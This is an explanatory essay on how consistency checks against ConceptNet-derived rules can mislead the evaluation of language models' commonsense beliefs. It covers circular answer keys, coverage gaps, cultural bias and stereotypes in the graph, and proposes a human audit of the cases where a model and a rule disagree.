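If the rules are true, a model that breaks one must be wrong somewhere, although the rule doesn't show which answer is wrong. But many rules have exceptions, and BeliefBank's rules have no published error rate. Even perfect rules wouldn't establish the claim about accuracy, because a model can satisfy them all while consistently classifying a swallow as a fish. That claim needs testing, and BeliefBank's test of it is partly circular.

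### The same rules on both sides of the test

BeliefBank uses the same set of rules to produce many of the silver labels in its answer key, to identify conflicting answers for the solver, and to define the consistency score. A false rule can therefore create a false label, and the solver then scores better for matching it.

Suppose a graph has three statements about penguins, along with the rules that seabirds are birds and that birds can fly. A person labels "a penguin is a seabird" true, and a program uses the rules to label "a penguin is a bird" and "a penguin can fly" true as well. If the model is right about all three statements, it disagrees with the label on the third.

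| Statement | Truth | Answer key | Model's answer (confidence) | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A penguin is a seabird | true | true, by hand | true (0.95) | true |
| A penguin is a bird | true | true, from the first rule | true (0.95) | true |
| A penguin can fly | false | true, from the second rule | false (0.6) | true |

If each rule has a weight of 0.7, the rule that birds can fly outweighs the model's confidence of 0.6, and the solver changes the answer about flying.

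| Score | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50% | 100% |
| F1 against the answer key | 80 | 100 |
| F1 against the truth | 100 | 80 |

The solver has spoiled a perfect set of answers, and both of the scores that a tester can see have gone up.

This probably doesn't explain most of the improvement in BeliefBank. Macaw's main fault was accepting false statements, such as that a poodle is a plant, and the solver raised F1 mostly by rejecting them. That gain would be an illusion only if a large share of the rejected statements were true. Exceptions like the penguin are too rare for that, at least among animals and plants.

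Even if every label were correct, the test would still be biased toward the solver. The program can derive labels only for statements that the rules reach, and the solver is best equipped to correct those same statements. It has no basis for correcting a statement that no rule connects to any other, so its advantage would probably have been smaller if the test had included more of these.

### How far the reply reaches

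People labelled some of BeliefBank's facts directly, so the answer key isn't just a copy of the rules. But Kassner and colleagues didn't report a separate score for those facts, so readers can't tell how much of the gain depends on labels derived from the rules.

The defender can also cite repairs that never used the rules. Adding random earlier answers about the same animal to Macaw's input raised F1 by 8.5 points, and ConCoRD, which took its relations from an NLI model, scored higher than the curated rules did. Neither method could have inherited the rules' mistakes, yet both moved answers towards the answer key, which suggests that the key is mostly right.

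An independent method can still make the same mistakes for different reasons. An NLI model that treats "penguins can't fly" as contradicting "birds can fly" would push a language model towards the same false label as the rule. ConCoRD's settings were also tuned on BeliefBank's calibration facts, whose labels presumably came from the same procedure.

Better evidence comes from Mitchell and colleagues' test of ConCoRD on ConVQA, a set of related questions about images, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" People had checked the 6,751 test questions. ConCoRD chose between each model's two most likely answers, which raised accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% for one image model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. Making answers more consistent can therefore make them more accurate when the answer key is independent of ConceptNet. However, the experiment used no rules from a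 graph, so it supports making answers consistent in general, not using ConceptNet to do it. REFLEX, by contrast, made answers much more consistent with almost no change in accuracy.

The same circularity affects a newer study, *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which used family stories from the CLUTRR benchmark. CLUTRR derives its answers from kinship rules, such as the rule that your sibling's father is your father, which is false for half-siblings with different fathers. A program applying the rules agreed with the answer key more than 99% of the time. When GPT-5 could also reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, it matched the key on 44.7% of a sample of questions, and on 89.0% after the team told it the rules. Most of GPT-5's apparent reasoning errors therefore came from not knowing the benchmark's conventions. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that the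 program's score measures agreement with the rules, not with real kinship, and estimate that about 47% of the questions also allow a reading with step-relatives or in-laws.

### How much is missing

ConceptNet does much better on correctness than on coverage. For *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021), crowdworkers judged 500 triples about well-known subjects from each of several commonsense graphs. They rated 96.0% of ConceptNet's triples as true at least sometimes, the highest share for any graph. The study also compared ConceptNet with about 22,600 short sentences that people had written about the properties of 638 concepts. ConceptNet had an exactly matching triple for 1.1% of the sentences, or 5.5% when close paraphrases also counted.

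These figures are probably too low, because a program compared the sentences by similarity and could miss a triple that expressed the same meaning in different words. The same problem affected the other graphs in the comparison, though, and the best of them matched 21.9%. That graph was less reliable, with only 67.8% of its triples rated as true at least sometimes.

*CommonsenseVIS* (2023) reports a much more favourable figure. An expert looked at 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and judged that ConceptNet contained the knowledge needed for 91 of them. But CommonsenseQA was built from ConceptNet, so it is surprising that nine questions needed knowledge from elsewhere. One of them asks which place might have the potato as its official vegetable, and the expected answer is "Maryland".

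ConceptNet's size also exaggerates its coverage because many triples repeat each other. In *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) compared sets of held-out triples with 100,000 others from the volunteers' statements. About 87% of the triples with the highest confidence scores were minor rewordings of a triple in the larger set, compared with about 31% of a random selection. For example, one set listed an egg as a food and the other listed it as a "type of food". A tester who prefers high-confidence triples may therefore end up checking the same few facts repeatedly.

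### Why a missing triple is not a false one

Some databases are complete enough that a missing entry means "no". For example, a passenger who isn't on the airline's list has no seat. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption. ConceptNet needs the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may be true or false, because its contributors recorded whatever occurred to them and didn't try to make complete lists of facts, such as every part of a sparrow.

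If a model says that sparrows have kidneys and ConceptNet has no such triple, a tester who marks the answer wrong penalizes the model for a correct answer. In the comparison with human-written sentences, treating missing triples as false would have marked at least 94% of the sentences false. ConceptNet could prevent this mistake by also recording false statements, but it contains hardly any negative triples.

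BeliefBank's forward rules avoid the problem because they draw no conclusion from a missing triple, but its backward rules are still affected, since a missing triple can leave something off the list of things that an entity with a tail could be.

Gaps in the rule set also limit what a good consistency score means. If no rule mentions kidneys, a model's beliefs about kidneys don't affect its score. A score of 97% measures only how well the model's answers fit the rules in the set.

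### From animals to medicine, law and ethics

BeliefBank's 85 test entities are all animals and plants, which suit if-then rules unusually well because biological classes form a hierarchy, most properties pass down it with few exceptions, and people seldom dispute the facts. Kassner and colleagues describe their setting as restricted and say that larger and more complex tasks need further development.

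Medicine lacks several of these advantages. A drug that helps most patients can harm someone with a particular kidney disease, so a useful rule has to include the dose and the patient's condition. Legal rules depend on the country and the year, so an agreement can be a valid contract in one place and void in another. A triple of two concepts and a relation cannot express such conditions. In ethics, people disagree about the rules themselves. A model that says lying is wrong but approves of a lie that saves a life breaks the rule "if X is a lie, X is wrong", yet many people would prefer its answers to perfectly consistent ones.

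The experiments on animals and plants show that a solver can use good rules to improve a model's answers, but not that anyone could write equally good rules for medicine, law or ethics.

### Whose common sense it is

Even on everyday statements, people agree less than the phrase "common sense" suggests. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people living in the United States. The statements included 581 from ConceptNet, along with proverbs, news and campaign emails. Participants judged whether they agreed with a statement and whether most other people would. The researchers combined these judgments into a score for how commonsensical each statement was. When they split the participants into random halves, the scores from the two halves had a correlation of only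 0.60.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that correct labels for commonsense statements probably don't exist, and that a model should be compared with a population of people instead. The correlation between scores from two halves of the raters is weaker support for this conclusion than it appears. Each statement had about 23 raters, and with only 11 or 12 in each half, chance alone would keep the scores from matching closely. Factual statements also scored 9 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. A statement like "Sparrows have feet" can have a correct label even if "eighty percent of success is showing up" can't. Using majority opinion in place of truth would also count popular misconceptions as correct.

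Stereotypes are a more serious objection, because a volunteer can enter a prejudice as easily as a fact. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, looked for them in ConceptNet 5.7. They listed 329 groups, defined by origin, gender, religion or profession, and collected more than 100,000 triples that mentioned at least one of them. They turned each triple into a sentence and hid the group's name so that a classifier's prejudice wouldn't affect the result. One classifier then rated the sentence's sentiment, and another rated its regard, meaning how favourably it presents the group.

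The sentiment classifier labeled 4.5% of the triples positive or negative instead of neutral, and the regard classifier labeled 3.4% that way. These rates varied widely between groups, and for some groups up to 17% of the triples expressed negative regard. The number of triples per group also ranged from none to thousands, so a tester would have far more material on some groups than others.

These percentages are rough, and the true share could be noticeably higher or lower than either estimate. When crowdworkers labelled 3,000 ConceptNet statements as a check, the sentiment classifier agreed with them 83.1% of the time, but most statements are neutral and therefore easy to classify. It caught only 26% of the statements that the crowdworkers considered prejudiced. The regard classifier caught 70%, but the crowdworkers agreed with only about a third of its prejudice labels.

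A stereotype does more harm once it becomes a rule. ConceptNet 5.7 linked "lawyer" to "dishonest" by RelatedTo, a vague relation that BeliefBank doesn't use. If a contributor had used HasProperty instead, the template would have produced "if X is a lawyer, X is dishonest". A model that denied that a lawyer was dishonest would then lose points for consistency, and a solver might flip its answer. Hand filtering should catch a rule this crude, and ConceptNet 5.8 has stricter filters for offensive associations, but a reviewer who shares a milder stereotype could still mistake it for common sense.

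Training can also carry stereotypes into a model. Mehrabi and colleagues examined COMeT, a language model that others had trained on ConceptNet to generate new triples, and found that it generated a triple in which Mexicans cause poverty. When they retrained it without the triples that either classifier had flagged, the share of its output that people rated neutral rose from 55.8% to 60.5%, but the quality rating fell from 55.8 to 49.9. This kind of automatic filtering evidently removes useful knowledge too, so reviewing a list of rules by hand is better when the list is short enough.

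Some common sense also differs between places without being prejudiced. Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, collected knowledge about six rituals, including weddings and funerals, from people in the United States and India. They warn against treating one, probably Western, version as universal. *Common to Whom?* (2026) makes the same criticism of commonsense benchmarks, and adds that work on Indian culture tends to treat India as uniform. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) cites a dataset in which about a quarter of the concepts sampled from non-Western cultures had no equivalent in WordNet. Some of BeliefBank's exclusivity rules come from WordNet, which can't produce rules about concepts it lacks.

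*mCSQA* (2024), a multilingual test built from ConceptNet, distinguishes common sense that speakers of every language are likely to share from common sense specific to one language. BeliefBank's rules about anatomy are mostly of the shared kind, since facts such as a swallow having wings don't vary by country. People differ more on whether a dog is a pet or a rabbit is food.

A Brazilian offshoot of Open Mind Common Sense recorded who contributed each statement. According to *Improving Human-Computer Interaction by Developing Culture-sensitive Applications based on Common Sense Knowledge* (2010), the project's software could build a separate graph for people of a given age, gender, education or region. A tester could then ask whether a model's answers fit the common sense of a particular group, which is a clearer question than whether they fit common sense in general.

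Asking a language model to decide wouldn't remove the cultural bias. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) describes an experiment in which models had to choose which country a universally true statement was about. The models chose the United States most often and Kenya least, although they had no reason to favour any country.

### When a strong model and a rule disagree

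In 2021, a tester could usually blame the model for a broken rule, because Macaw made so many mistakes. The better the model, the less safe this becomes. Suppose the model is right that a thing belongs to some class, and the question is whether it has a property that the rule assigns to it. Let r be the share of cases in which the rule gives the wrong conclusion, and m the share in which the model does. If their errors are independent, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and the share of disagreements that are the rule's fault is

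r(1 − m) ÷ [r(1 − m) + m(1 − r)]

With rules that are wrong in 5% of cases, the result depends heavily on the model:

| Model's error rate | Disagreements caused by a wrong rule |
|---|---|
| 30% | 11% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how the same rule set can be a good answer key for a weak model and a bad one for a strong model. Errors that the model and the rule share don't appear in the table, because the two agree in those cases.

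People can find out which side is wrong by judging a sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model. A sound procedure would look something like this:

1. Ask the model each question in several wordings, and set aside the cases where its answer changes.
2. Draw a random sample of the remaining disagreements, with a limit on how many come from any one rule. Otherwise a single bad rule about animals could fill the sample.
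3. Add some cases where the model and the rule agree, to look for errors that they share.
4. Give the judges plain statements, such as "a penguin is a bird" and "a penguin can fly", without the rule or the model's answers. Let them consult reference works.
5. Have at least two people judge each statement as true, false, ambiguous or dependent on circumstances, and bring in a third when they differ.
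6. Reveal the sources, and record whether the fault lay with the model's belief about the class, its belief about the property, the rule or the wording.

With 400 disagreements, the estimated share caused by bad rules would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The judges' decisions would also show which rules to delete or restrict. Audits of commonsense benchmarks suggest that the effort would be worthwhile. In audits cited by Nguyen and colleagues, new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers.

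Jwa and colleagues ran a related exercise, but with language models as the judges. To test whether their automatic check could find real errors in a knowledge graph, they had models compare the graph's facts with Wikidata, a public database. The models labelled the facts in two passes, and a further judgement settled ties. When GPT-5 repeated the work independently, the number of errors changed but the main conclusion didn't. The team advises against reusing the labels as verified facts, which is a good reason to have people make the final decision.

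### What checks against a graph can catch

The same paper measures how well a graph's mistakes can be found using only the graph's own facts. Jwa and colleagues gave language models small sets of facts from knowledge graphs, mostly Freebase, a large database about people, places and other entities. Their consistency check tests each fact against the others. For example, Mia can't be both Sara's child and Sara's sister, so if a set lists her as both, at least one of those facts must be wrong.

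When the team planted contradictions like this, the check detected between 83% and 100% of them. But the check works only if other facts connect the same two entities by a second route. In the small sets that the team selected for questions written by people, only 2.5% of facts about named entities had such a route. On the real errors identified by the language models, the check did no better than chance, scoring 0.52 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

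A second check tests whether an answer follows from the facts, so it can pass an answer that follows from a false one. Putting a wrong fact into the graph before selecting the facts for a question led to an undetected wrong answer in 41% to 98% of the affected questions, depending on the benchmark. The check was still useful for deciding when to trust an answer. On a set of questions reserved for this purpose, answers that passed it and had no competing answer were right 89.8% of the time on one benchmark and 95.9% on another. However, only 17.6% of the questions on the first benchmark and 4.9% on the second had such an answer.

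Freebase stores facts about individuals, so these percentages don't transfer directly to commonsense rules. The need for a second route should be at least as much of a problem in a graph as sparse as ConceptNet. Larger sets of facts have more connections, and with 100 facts per question instead of about 15, 93% of the sets had at least one fact with a second route. But where the check had evidence, it also flagged 27.6% of the facts that had not been confirmed as errors, so a person would still have to review the flagged facts.

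### The case for an external standard

One advantage of a knowledge graph over most alternatives is that anyone can read it. Mehrabi and colleagues could count the triples about each group because the full list is public. Nobody can list the general rules that a language model follows, so a tester can only ask questions and infer the rules from the answers.

The graph is also largely independent of the model under test. Volunteers contributed most of ConceptNet's original statements long before today's language models existed, so their misconceptions can't have shaped those statements. The independence isn't complete, because ConceptNet is public and may be in the model's training data. Using a model to filter the rules reduces that independence further. Still, if the model under test wrongly believes that spiders are insects, the graph has a fair chance of contradicting it.

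People can also correct the rules one at a time, which they can't do once training has built the rules into a model. After a correction, the answer key may still contain labels derived from the old rule, but a program can recompute them.

A model that writes its own rules has much better coverage than a knowledge graph, because it can produce a rule about lungs, contracts or weddings whenever a question requires one. REFLEX writes its rules in English, so a person can read those too. But the rules can repeat the mistakes in the beliefs they are meant to check, and even if someone corrects a rule, the model can write the faulty version again for the next question. ConCoRD uses a separate NLI model, which restores some independence, but it replaces a list of general rules with thousands of judgements about pairs of sentences, which are much harder to review.

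The graph and the model can complement each other. The model can generate rules for subjects that the graph lacks, and comparing the two can reveal contradictions on subjects that both cover. People would then review those contradictions and a sample of the model's new rules, instead of every rule.
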